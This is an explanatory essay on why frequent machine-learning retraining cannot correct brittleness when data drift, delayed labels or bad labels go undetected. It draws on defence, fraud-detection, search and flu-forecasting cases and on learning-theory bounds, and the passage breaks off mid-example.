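# Why rapid model updating does not fix brittleness when data degradation goes unnoticed

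## The argument and the update loop it concerns

Engineers produce a machine-learning model by fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The model tends to work while the world resembles those examples and to fail when it no longer does. The usual remedy is to collect newer examples, refit the model and deploy it more often, such as nightly instead of once a year. Critics object that a team can update its model daily and still be running a wrong one. The update process may not reveal that the data have gone bad, and recent data seldom contain the rare event that will matter next week.

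A US Air Force test illustrates the failure at issue. Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* relays the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program did well when it looked for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above, its accuracy dropped to "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

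In Simpson's account, that 90 percent is the confidence the program attached to its own answers, although the headline presents it as a success rate. If such confidence figures were reliable, about nine in ten of those answers would have been right, but only about one in four was. An operator who saw only the confidence figure would have had no reason to worry. Simpson blamed the people rather than the software, saying "we fed it the wrong training data". His account is an anecdote, with no sample size and no measured accuracy for the favourable condition. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account cannot show which of them caused the errors.

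Faster updates would probably have helped once the testers had overhead images labeled with the right answers. But the testers knew the program was failing only because this was a test and somebody knew where the missiles were. If the program had been deployed and its developers had retrained it every night on more oblique images, each new model would still have failed on overhead ones.

### Brittleness and the call for more data

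Engineers call a system brittle when it fails outside the narrow range of conditions for which people built or trained it, and *brittleness* has that meaning here. The definition comes from Mary "Missy" Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a brittle algorithm as one that "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". In one of her examples, a speech system understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. In others, a driverless car's vision software fails to recognise a lane marking partly covered by snow or a road sign with a branch hanging across it, though any driver would recognise them.

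Cummings writes that many engineers, faced with the branch, will say they just need more examples of partly hidden signs. She asks how much of this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" is practical, or even possible. Every new sensor needs a large body of training data, as does every new set of conditions an existing sensor meets, and often somebody has to go out and collect it. Getting this data is harder for armed forces than for carmakers. Defense One reports that armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery but very little of anything else, and that Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph from all sides than pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones.

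Cummings also attributes the problem to machine learning working upward from sensor data, without the top-down reasoning that lets a driver infer where the lane runs under the snow. She made that judgement in 2021, and AI systems have changed a good deal since, but her complaint about the workload does not depend on it. That complaint does assume that the engineers know which gap to fill, as they did once somebody had noticed the branch. When nobody has noticed that a model is failing, nobody sets out to collect new examples, so the effort of collecting them is irrelevant.

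### The update loop, followed through a fraud model

A bank might score every card payment for fraud and refit its model each night. This is an *update loop*, the repeated cycle of collecting data, labelling it, retraining, checking, releasing and monitoring. The bank makes assumptions at every stage.

In the collecting step, the bank stores each payment as a row of numbers giving the amount, merchant type, country, hour, and time since the last purchase. The model computes a fraud score from that row. The bank assumes that each column still means what it meant when the model was last fitted, and that recorded payments resemble those it will judge tomorrow.

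**Labelling.** Each row needs a *label*, the correct answer, which here is "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Many fraud labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge. They typically have one to three months to do so, after which the bank records an undisputed payment as legitimate. A "legitimate" label therefore often means that nobody complained. The wait between a prediction and its correct answer is the *label delay*, and it can by itself keep a model retrained every night months behind current fraud. Some teams shorten the wait with *pseudo-labels*, the model's own predictions entered as if they were correct answers.

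*Retraining* means fitting the model again on newer data and replacing the deployed version. *Incremental learning* instead adjusts the deployed model slightly after each new labelled payment. *Test-time adaptation* changes the model using only the incoming payments, without labels. Ordinary retraining searches for the settings that best reproduce the recorded labels, and it runs the same way whether those labels are true or false.

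Before release, the bank checks the new version on labelled rows that it kept out of training. A good result means that the model agrees with those labels. If customers have overlooked a new kind of fraud, its labels are wrong in the test rows too, so a model that misses it can still score well.

**Releasing.** The live system must now compute every column the same way as the training system. This goes wrong for organisational reasons. In *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance*, Chen, Dorn and colleagues (2023) describe a retraining pipeline at the defence contractor General Atomics. They observe that model development and deployment usually belong to at least two separate teams, which must pass a great many variables between them.

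**Monitoring.** In the General Atomics design, monitoring software records performance in real time to catch misclassifications and send them back into training. But the software can identify a misclassification only if somebody supplies the correct label. The bank can immediately observe response times, crashes, missing values and the share of payments the model flags. It can also run a *drift detector*, a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when recent data or recent errors differ from those in a reference period. Until labels arrive, the detector can compare only the data.

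*Silent degradation* is a fall in accuracy that triggers no error message or alarm. Conventional software often crashes when it fails, but a fraud model that gives a stolen card a score of 0.03 still returns a valid number, and the payment goes through. An update loop is *unaware* if none of its signals depends on the model's current true accuracy. To get such a signal, a bank can draw an *audit sample*, which is a random selection of live payments, pay investigators to label it independently of the model, and count the model's errors.

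### How data go bad

*Degraded data* are data that no longer represent the current task. One cause is a change in the world, such as holidaymakers starting to pay abroad or a criminal gang finding a new trick. Another is a fault in a sensor or data pipeline, such as a supplier's feed that starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars. The third is bad labels. For example, a backlog in the disputes office can leave thousands of stolen-card payments marked as legitimate.

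A little notation separates the cases. Write *x* for the row that describes a payment and *y* for the true answer. P(x) is then the probability of each kind of payment, and P(y|x) is the probability that a payment of a given kind is fraudulent. Together they describe the whole task, since P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x). Any change over time in the distribution of a system's data is *data drift*. It is *covariate shift* when P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not: the inputs differ, but the right answer for a given input is what it was. It is *concept drift* when P(y|x) changes, so that the same input now calls for a different answer. (Some authors use "concept drift" for all data drift.)

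An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Of 100,000 payments, 2,000 come from abroad. Fraud runs at 5 percent among foreign payments and 0.1 percent among domestic ones, which makes 100 foreign frauds and 98 domestic, or 198 in total. In summer, foreign payments rise to 10,000 of the 100,000 while both rates stay the same, and the total climbs to 590. This is covariate shift, and a model that learned the 5 percent rate for foreign payments is still right about them. If foreign payments instead stay at 2,000 but a gang pushes their fraud rate to 20 percent, the total rises only to 498. This is concept drift, and the model now underestimates foreign fraud by a factor of four. The mix of payments, which is most of what the bank can see before disputes come in, has not changed.

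Covariate shift can still do great harm if the inputs move to where the model has seen few examples. The Air Force test looks like an example. A missile seen from above is still a missile, so the right answers had not changed, but the program had learned from views at other angles.

The broken feed fits neither definition neatly. A payment stored as 5,000 used to mean $5,000 and now means $50, so both P(x) and P(y|x) change in the bank's records even though nothing has changed in the shops. Bad labels don't change the true P(y|x), but they make the recorded answers depart from it.

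The right response depends on the cause, so faster updating is not a general cure. If the world has changed, the model needs fresh, correctly labelled data, but if the labels have gone wrong, the newest data are the worst to learn from, and last month's model may well be better than tonight's. With the broken feed, retraining may adapt the model to amounts in cents, and it will then be wrong again when an engineer repairs the feed.

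### Who relies on speed

The US Navy's Project AMMO aims to speed up updates to the detection models aboard unmanned underwater vehicles that hunt for mines. In the fall of 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, engaged five companies to build tools for monitoring, retraining and redeploying those models. A year later the Navy tried the tools in an exercise. Crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models against a wider set of threats, and the updated models went back to the operators. Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the time needed for an update fell by 97 percent. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the change as six months to a few days.

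Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* covered a 2025 award to Domino Data Lab, the company that ties the tools together. By the spring of 2026, the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) reported that the newest contract was worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year.

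The baseline for these comparisons varies. Defense Daily gives six months, while Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that retraining fell from twelve months to six days and deployment from six months to six days. Even the smaller reduction is a real achievement, but all of these figures measure time, and none measures how many more mines the updated models find.

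AMMO includes monitoring as well as fast updates. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* page describes software that detects data drift in unstructured data and helps developers trace the cause of a problem, and its *Arize Ai* page lists monitoring of both models and data. Military Times adds that the Navy can track how well its models perform in the field, identify failures and push corrections. The Navy has therefore bought a good part of what critics of fast updating ask for. The hard part is confirming whether a model was right. The organisers of an exercise can know where the targets are, but in a strait that an enemy has mined, a mine that the model missed may stay unknown until another search, or a ship, finds it.

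Chen and colleagues report that automating General Atomics' pipeline cut the time to run it by 75 percent and that model accuracy rose by 10 percent. These are a contractor's figures for its own product, but a gain in accuracy is believable because people reviewed and labelled the data, and retraining on good labels should improve a model.

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), ordered its AI office to have vendors' latest models in service "within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The department wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed testing and certification among the potential "blockers" to remove. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*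 (2026) notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also pressed for rapid adoption of commercial models, but with far less specific plans.

Deployment has been slower in practice. The department unveiled GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said others would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models arrived on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. These were new products, not updates to models already on the portal, so they are a poor test of the 30-day rule, but they do suggest how much checking someone thought necessary.

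The 30-day rule and Project AMMO are both called "updating", but they work differently. Under Project AMMO, the Navy retrains a mine detector on data from its own sensors, so the new version can learn to recognise a mine found last week but can also learn from that week's labelling mistakes. Under the 30-day rule, the Pentagon replaces one release of ChatGPT with the next, which OpenAI has already trained on data it chose. Mislabelled sonar images in a Navy database do not corrupt that model, but it also learns nothing from the Navy's recent data unless someone supplies that data separately. The vendor's work may make the newer release more capable and less brittle, which is a good reason to want it, but its accuracy on a particular military task still has to be measured on that task.

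### The argument in numbered steps

The case against relying on speed can now be set out.

1. An update on new data can teach a model only what those data and their labels contain.
2. The update loop may have no signal that depends on the model's present true accuracy.
3. Rare events are absent, or nearly absent, from recent data.
4. Therefore the speed of updating, by itself, guarantees neither accuracy under present conditions nor robustness under unusual ones.

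The parts of the argument come from different sources. Simpson's remark about the wrong training data is a short version of the first premise, which can be stated more exactly. The bank wants to know the model's error rate on today's payments, judged by the true answers, but it can only compute the error rate on stored payments, judged by the recorded answers. The computed rate is a sound estimate of the rate the bank wants if the stored payments follow today's P(x) and the recorded answers follow today's P(y|x). Frequent retraining is not itself one of these conditions. It can help meet them by bringing in newer rows, but only if those rows are sound.

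Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, made a claim close to the second premise. He told FlightGlobal (2020) that an AI forced to choose about something new "doesn't have the wherewithal to know that its choice is shallow or forced", and lacks the "audit ability" that people have. Roper was describing the model, whereas the premise concerns the whole loop, including the people in it. This makes the premise easier to escape, because an organisation can check its model every week even if the model can't check itself.

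Cummings is the closest source for the third premise. She points out that each new set of conditions requires data that someone may have to collect. With a shorter update cycle, rare events still occur at the same rate, so each update includes fewer of them on average.

The January memo also calls for "gathering feedback within days not years", which partly defends it, because a fast loop shortens the life of bad models as well as good ones. But whether the loop corrects errors depends on what the feedback measures. The memo orders metrics for deployment velocity, cycle time, usage and mission impact. Deployment velocity and cycle time would look excellent even for a model that was wrong every day, and usage might too until users noticed the errors. Mission impact could register the errors if whoever measures it has independent knowledge of the right answers.

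So the argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is true of some systems and false of others. An advertising system that predicts clicks gets the outcomes of most of its predictions within minutes. A falling hit rate shows up quickly and the next update can correct it, so faster updating is better, at least for the common cases. The fraud model gets much of this information only after weeks or months, however often the bank retrains it.

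## How a frequently updated model can stay out of date

How current the bank's fraud model is depends more on the date of the newest confirmed fraud in its training data than on the date of its last refit. Three delays separate that fraud from the model's release: the label delay, the training time, and the deployment time (testing, approval and rollout). The live model then keeps ageing until the bank replaces it.

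Suppose labels take 30 days to arrive, and training and deployment together take one day. With weekly retraining, the newest fraud the live model has learned from is between 31 and 38 days old, or 34.5 days on average. Daily retraining lowers the average to 31.5 days, and hourly retraining to just over 31. If the bank instead got its labels in 10 days, perhaps by paying investigators to call cardholders, the average would fall to 14.5 days even with weekly retraining.

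In the Navy's mine-hunting project, by contrast, retraining and redeployment used to take six months or more. Cutting them to days therefore removed most of the delay, at least for sonar data that somebody could label quickly.

### What a 30-day label delay costs

Suppose a team retrains a model every day on the newest labels, which arrive after a 30-day delay. The model is 90 percent accurate once it has learned the current pattern and 60 percent accurate when it has learned only the previous one. If the pattern changes every 60 days, the labels that arrive in the first 30 days after a change all describe the old pattern, so accuracy is 60 percent. For the other 30 days it is 90 percent, and the average is 75 percent.

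If the pattern changes every 30 days, the labels for each pattern start to arrive just as that pattern ends. Accuracy then stays at 60 percent, even though the team deploys a new model every day.

When each pattern lasts P days and labels arrive L days late, where L is at most P, average accuracy is 90 − 30 × L/P percent.

| Each pattern lasts | Average accuracy, labels after 30 days | Average accuracy, labels after 10 days |
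|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| 120 days | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 days | 75% | 85% |
| 30 days | 60% | 80% |

Hourly retraining would not change these figures. The top row shows that the delay hardly matters if the world changes once a year.

The team's nightly test can miss the loss. If it checks each new model on held-out rows from the newest labelled day, the model scores 90 percent, because the test rows are as old as the training rows. The 60 percent shows up only when the team scores the predictions its live models made a month ago against the labels that have since come in. That check takes little work and is worth running, but its result is always a month old.

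The example is simplified. Patterns change suddenly and at regular intervals, and none of them returns. Every label arrives after exactly 30 days and is correct. Training and deployment take no time, and one day of labels is enough to learn a pattern fully. Some of these assumptions make the model perform better than it would in practice, since a real one usually needs more than a day's labels. Others make it perform worse, since some cardholders complain within hours and a gradual change would do less damage at first.

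### How much of the past to train on

Even with instant labels, the team has to decide how many past examples to use. A short window contains too few examples to pin down the right model, while a long one includes examples from a world that has since changed. Learning theorists express the trade-off as a bound on the model's error above the best possible, which is of order

√(d/W) + ΔW.

Here W is the number of recent examples in the window, and *d* is the VC dimension of the model family, a measure of its complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine inputs has *d* = 10. The drift rate Δ limits how much any model's error rate can change between one example and the next as the task changes. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as W grows. The second is drift error, which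 grows with W because the oldest example in the window is W steps out of date.

For *d* = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the sum is about 0.33 with a window of 100 examples, nearly all of it from sampling error, and about 0.54 with a window of 5,000, nearly all of it from drift. The sum is smallest, at about 0.19, when W = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), or about 630 examples. Sampling error then contributes 0.13 and drift 0.06. These figures ignore constants, so they illustrate how the two errors trade off but don't predict any real system's error.

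The minimum is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), so drift must be eight times slower to halve it. The bound has no term for the retraining interval because it already assumes a model fitted on the newest examples available. More frequent retraining can, at most, bring a real system to that point.

If labels arrive *k* examples late, every example in the window is *k* steps older, and the drift term becomes Δ(W + k). With the same drift rate, a delay of 1,000 examples adds as much as 0.1 to the bound, and changing the window size W cannot remove that increase.

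### Where the formula comes from, and what it assumes

The mathematics goes back to *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994), which introduces the problem through Rip van Winkle. In its example, Rip wakes at intervals, judges one possible course of action, and hears the right answer just before he goes back to sleep. The problem is to determine how long he can nap without losing touch with the world.

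Their conditions are generous. The inputs always come from the same distribution, only the right answers drift, and the labels contain no errors. Under those conditions, a learner can keep its error rate at ε if the drift per example, Δ, is no more than about ε²/d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Equivalently, the error is about √(dΔ). *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives this result in its review of early work. For the values above, the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the cube root.

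The cube root comes from a harder problem, which Barve and Long (1996) studied in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*. They let inputs and answers drift together and did not require any model in the family to be perfect. The tolerable drift rate then falls to about ε³/d. They proved a matching limit, up to a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can avoid the cube root in general. They also showed that it returns to about ε²/d if only the inputs drift and the right answers stay fixed and free of errors. Covariate shift is therefore the milder problem in theory, provided the family contains a correct model.

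Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, derived the cube root again for a learner that minimises its errors on the most recent examples. They measured drift by its largest effect on any model's expected loss, the definition of Δ used above. Their theorem assumes independent examples, a bounded loss and a cap on the drift at each step. They stress that the bound should not be expected to fall to zero as the sample grows, whereas it would if the distribution did not change.

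The bank meets few of these conditions. One gang's payments are not independent of each other, and a new trick may appear overnight. The 2012 theorem covers identical payments that have different true answers, but not a disputes office that records the wrong answers.

The bank also doesn't know Δ, which it would need to compute the best window. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses a window without knowing the drift rate. It starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it compares the error rate of each model in the family on the shorter and longer windows. If any model's two rates differ by more than sampling noise can explain, the task has changed, and the algorithm stops at the shorter window. The resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the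 best window. However, the algorithm still needs correct labels for the newest examples.

### Two companies with fast labels

Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, faced the window trade-off in March 2020. Its model predicts whether a shopper will find an item on the shelf, and panic buying emptied the shelves. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that the model's accuracy metric fell from 93 percent to 61 percent. Engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, retuned the model's settings, and recomputed its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered to about 85 percent.

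Instacart's labels arrive quickly because shoppers mark each item as found or not found while they are in the store, so the fall was visible and data from the new conditions soon accumulated. It is unclear from Vanian's report how much of the recovery came from the shorter window, since the company changed several things at once and the panic buying may also have eased. Instacart later said that its models adapt slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many observations. Its engineers now also adjust the cut-off at which an item counts as available, which doesn't require retraining.

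Microsoft's Bing search engine, which predicts clicks on advertisements, gets its labels even faster. In *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction*, Iyer, Acharya and colleagues (2018) updated a click model every day on about two million new examples and compared it with a copy they did not update. After three months, the updated model scored nearly 1.5 percent better on a measure of how well its probabilities matched the clicks. The margin is small, but the team considered it significant for its system.

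The same experiments give less support to freshness for its own sake, because for Bing a long training history helped more than the latest week of data. Iyer and colleagues also refitted a model from scratch every day on the previous week's data. On several days it did worse than the incrementally updated model, and its performance dropped sharply twice when the data shifted. They then tested incremental models whose updates had stopped at various dates. One that had not been updated for more than two months kept most of its gains and still beat a model refitted on a single week's data about a month before the test.

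### Scheduled retraining against alarms

If retraining costs money, it seems sensible to wait until something has gone wrong. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested that idea in August 2026 with 3,933 simulated runs. Four policies competed:

- retraining on a fixed schedule
- retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold
- retraining when a drift detector found a change in the errors
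- never retraining

Each of the three active policies could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per run. A new model went live 11, 105 or 520 examples after the decision to train it, and Dasari also tested delays of 3 and 2,050 examples in extra runs. The experiments used one artificial dataset and two real ones, LUFlow (benign and malicious network traffic) and LendingClub (repaid and defaulted loans). The right answers changed abruptly, gradually or back and forth.

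In half of the comparison, the model stayed frozen between retrainings, and in the other half it learned incrementally between them. Average accuracy after the change was as follows:

| Policy | Artificial data: frozen / incremental | LUFlow: frozen / incremental | LendingClub: frozen / incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 65.8% / 77.1% | 84.4% / 95.7% | 70.4% / 70.2% |
| Error threshold | 61.1% / 77.2% | 75.8% / 96.2% | 66.7% / 71.3% |
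| Drift detector | 58.1% / 77.2% | 71.2% / 96.1% | 69.2% / 70.4% |
| Never retrain | 50.5% / 77.4% | 28.7% / 96.0% | 48.9% / 71.5% |

With frozen models, the blind schedule had the best average on all three datasets. On the artificial data, it beat the error threshold by 8.6 percentage points after an abrupt change and 9.8 during a gradual one, and it beat the drift detector by 9.0 and 16.0 points, respectively.

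The triggered policies lost mainly because they used their budgets badly. Dasari set the error threshold at 27 percent, a little above the normal error rate of about 24 percent, so chance fluctuations kept crossing it. In the runs with an 11-example delay, the threshold policy used up its whole budget before the change. The drift detector, by contrast, used only 30 percent of its budget because gradual change never produced a sharp enough contrast in the errors.

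The simulator allowed no new retraining while another was under way, so a schedule of one every 500 examples, with a delay of 520 examples, skipped every second retraining. A company whose nightly retraining takes 25 hours could lose half its updates this way. But after an abrupt change, a long delay raised the error-threshold policy's score from 49.3 to 71.7 percent, because having to wait between retrainings kept it from wasting its budget early.

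The schedule's advantage depends partly on the set-up. So few retrainings were allowed that wasting one on a false alarm did real harm, and a team that could retrain after every alarm would not have this problem. In the runs with a single change on artificial data, the change began halfway through, when the schedule still had about half its retrainings left. When the pattern switched back and forth, the error threshold did 4.1 points better, although that difference was not statistically significant. Each real dataset had only three separate streams, too few for firm conclusions about small differences.

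### The strongest evidence for fast updating

Dasari's results with incremental learning do not support the case against fast updating. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference of practical importance, which Dasari defined in advance as more than 2 percentage points with at least a moderate effect size. A policy of never retraining did as well as any other. Lengthening the delay before a retrained model went live, from 3 examples to 2,050, also made no measurable difference.

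"Never retraining" is a misleading name for those runs, because the model updated after every example. On LUFlow, these updates kept accuracy at 96 percent, while a frozen model without retraining fell to 29 percent. A team with immediate, correct labels and a model that it can safely adjust in small steps probably has little need for an elaborate retraining policy.

Dasari used a simple linear classifier, and a large neural network might behave differently. The more important limit is that every label arrived immediately after the prediction. Dasari expects late labels to hurt the triggered policies further and left them for future work. Late labels would also hold back incremental learning, since the model cannot learn from a label before it arrives. With a 30-day label delay, the calculation in the earlier example applies unchanged to incremental learning.

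In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a decision rule to choose, batch by batch, whether to update a model that predicts flight delays. The rule updated the model on 1.6 percent of batches, compared with 9.9 percent for a fixed schedule of every tenth batch. The model scored 0.21 on F1 under the rule and 0.17 under the schedule. F1 combines missed delays with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Delaying the labels by up to ten batches of 200 flights did not lower the rule's score.

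This is weak evidence that label delay is harmless, because the underlying model did little better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on late flights and on punctual ones, was 50.6 percent under the learned rule and 50.9 percent under the ten-batch schedule, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outdated data could therefore hardly make the model worse. The experiment is better evidence that a team can update less often without doing worse.

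### When retraining is worth its cost

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) look for the retraining schedule with the lowest total cost, counting both the model's errors and each retraining. Suppose a bank scores 100,000 payments a week, an average error costs $1 and a retraining costs $10,000. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every week since the last retraining, the extra errors cost $100 in the first week, $200 in the second, and about $10,000 in total after 14 weeks. Retraining roughly every 14 weeks is then cheapest, and retraining nightly would cost far more.

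Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. T is the number of periods, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by what a period would cost if every prediction were wrong. L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models from consecutive periods. For the bank, over 52 weeks, α is 0.1 and L is 0.001, so the limit is 42, far above the three or four retrainings the bank needs. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out retraining altogether than for setting a schedule. To set the schedule, they forecast the accuracy of present and future models from the record of earlier ones, and this beat the existing methods they tried on seven datasets.

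*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, under which a team should retrain when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping a stale model. If an unnecessary retraining costs $1,000, and a stale model would lose $500 a day for ten days before anyone intervened, the threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 20 percent. Katz concedes that the rule is of little use for systems such as ad bidding that update almost continuously, where the useful decision is how much to learn from each observation.

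Katz's rule assumes that retraining after a change avoids most of the cost of staleness. With a 30-day label delay, retraining avoids none of that cost during the first 30 days, because the new model would learn the old pattern again. Even if the bank were certain that fraud had changed, it would gain nothing by retraining that night and would do better to spend the $1,000 on investigators until the labels arrive.

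### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008, using search queries to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes a week or two to collect and publish that figure, while Google could publish an estimate every day. Google's engineers tested 50 million common queries against past CDC figures and kept the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, a review of online disease surveillance.

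Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009. That September, Google released an updated model that used data from the start of the pandemic, as Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. The update had new data and reliable labels, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* credits it with better estimates of the second wave.

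The estimates then went from too low to too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, report that by February 2013 Flu Trends was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. They found overestimates in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 (a figure quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*). Flu Trends also put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late. Google revised the model in 2013, and *Google Flu Trends Spatial Variability Validated Against Emergency Department Influenza-Related Visits* records another update in 2014. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

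Flu Trends is an imperfect example of the case against fast updating, because Google published new estimates daily but revised the model only a few times in six years. Its errors were also visible, since anyone could compare the estimates with the CDC's figures two weeks later. Lazer and colleagues did so, and found that combining Flu Trends with the delayed CDC data and continually recalibrating it gave better results than either source alone. They wrote that this information could have largely corrected the system's errors.

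More frequent updates would therefore have helped if they had used the CDC's figures. Google's engineers had chosen to leave previous CDC reports out of the model. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), by the same researchers, criticised that decision again. Search counts alone, however recent, could not distinguish people who had flu from people who had seen it on the news.

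## What a model cannot learn about its accuracy without correct answers

Anyone could check Google Flu Trends against the CDC's figures, but a bank that is still waiting for cardholders to dispute charges has only the payments and its model's scores. These sometimes show that something has changed. But a short proof shows that if the payments look the same as before, no analysis of them can reveal that the model has become less accurate.

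### Unchanged inputs hide changed answers

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 100,000 daily payments are late-night purchases of $50 gift cards. Ten of them are fraudulent, and the model gives each purchase a fraud score of 0.01. A gang then starts buying the same gift cards at the same hours with stolen card details, while an equal number of honest buyers move to another shop. The bank still records 1,000 such purchases a day, but 500 are now fraudulent. This is pure concept drift, because P(y|x) has changed and P(x) has not.

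The bank might monitor the average score, the share of payments flagged, the mix of merchants or the model's confidence. All of these fail for the same reason:

1. The model is fixed, so the same payment always gets the same score and the same confidence.
2. Any figure the bank computes from a day's payments, scores and confidences therefore depends on the payments alone.
3. If the payments follow the same joint distribution as before, so does that figure.
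4. An alarm that goes off when the figure crosses a threshold therefore goes off exactly as often as before.

If the bank has tuned its alarm to go off by chance on one day in 100, the alarm will still go off on one day in 100 after the gang arrives. A more sensitive threshold would produce more alarms, but it would produce just as many without the gang. Watching for longer doesn't help either if the distribution of the whole sequence of payments stays the same.

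The word "joint" in the third step matters because each purchase might look normal even when the purchases as a group do not. If the gang bought its cards in bursts of 20, for example, a measure of clustering could detect the pattern. The proof also doesn't cover evidence from outside these data, such as a phone call from an angry cardholder.

The proof assumes a fixed model, but it also applies to nightly retraining until disputes about the new fraud come in. Until then, the bank retrains on the same labels it would have had without the gang, so it gets the same model. Once the disputes arrive, the new model will score gift cards higher and the average score will jump. That jump comes from the labels, and the bank could have seen the problem sooner by counting disputes.

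*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the example of a city-centre flat that loses value during the COVID-19 pandemic although the flat itself has not changed. The thesis proposes monitoring how much each input contributes to each prediction, which can be more sensitive than monitoring the inputs themselves. But those contributions are also computed from the inputs and the model, so the proof applies to them too. Mougan Navarro accepts that identifying concept drift requires labelled data.

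### When the inputs change a little

Real criminals often leave traces, so the inputs usually change at least slightly. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a bound for this case, while noting that the basic limit is folklore among researchers who study drift. For any detector that uses only a fixed model's scores on a batch of inputs,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ).

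Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of normal batches that the detector passes and the share of changed batches that it flags. δ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a whole batch, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The detector's balanced accuracy can be at most 50 percent if δ is 0 and at most 55 percent if δ is 0.1.

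The bound depends on two standard results. No test can tell two distributions apart better than the distance between them allows, and computing a score from the data cannot increase that distance. A bank with many payments has an advantage, since a small change in each payment can add up to a large δ over 100,000 of them. But fraudsters have a reason to keep δ small, because a scheme lasts longer when its payments are closer to honest ones.

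A large δ doesn't mean the model has become worse. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) describes a change in which the inputs and the answers both shift but the relation between them stays the same. It shows that a monitor that scores how well each answer fits its input would not detect this change. An alarm on the inputs could go off, even though a model that had learned the relation would be as accurate as before.

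### What it takes to estimate accuracy

Suppose a team has perfect knowledge of the old distribution, including its labels, and of the new inputs, but has no new labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the team can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its knowledge and its assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(y|x).

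If the data are consistent with two versions of P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, some classifier would have a different accuracy under each, and the team cannot tell from the data which version is true. If only one version is possible, the team can compute the accuracy, but it could also use that P(y|x) to build the best possible model. Measuring a model's accuracy without labels is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best model.

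Teams estimate accuracy without correct answers for the new data by making assumptions about what has changed. Covariate shift assumes that the right answers for a given input stay the same. *Label shift* assumes that the overall share of fraud changes but that fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. Under either assumption, the bank can reweight its old labelled payments to match the new inputs and then count the model's errors.

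The two assumptions can give very different answers. In the invented example, 2,000 of 100,000 payments came from abroad. Of those, 100 were fraudulent, as were 98 of the domestic payments. Suppose foreign payments now rise to 3,000 and no disputes have come in yet.

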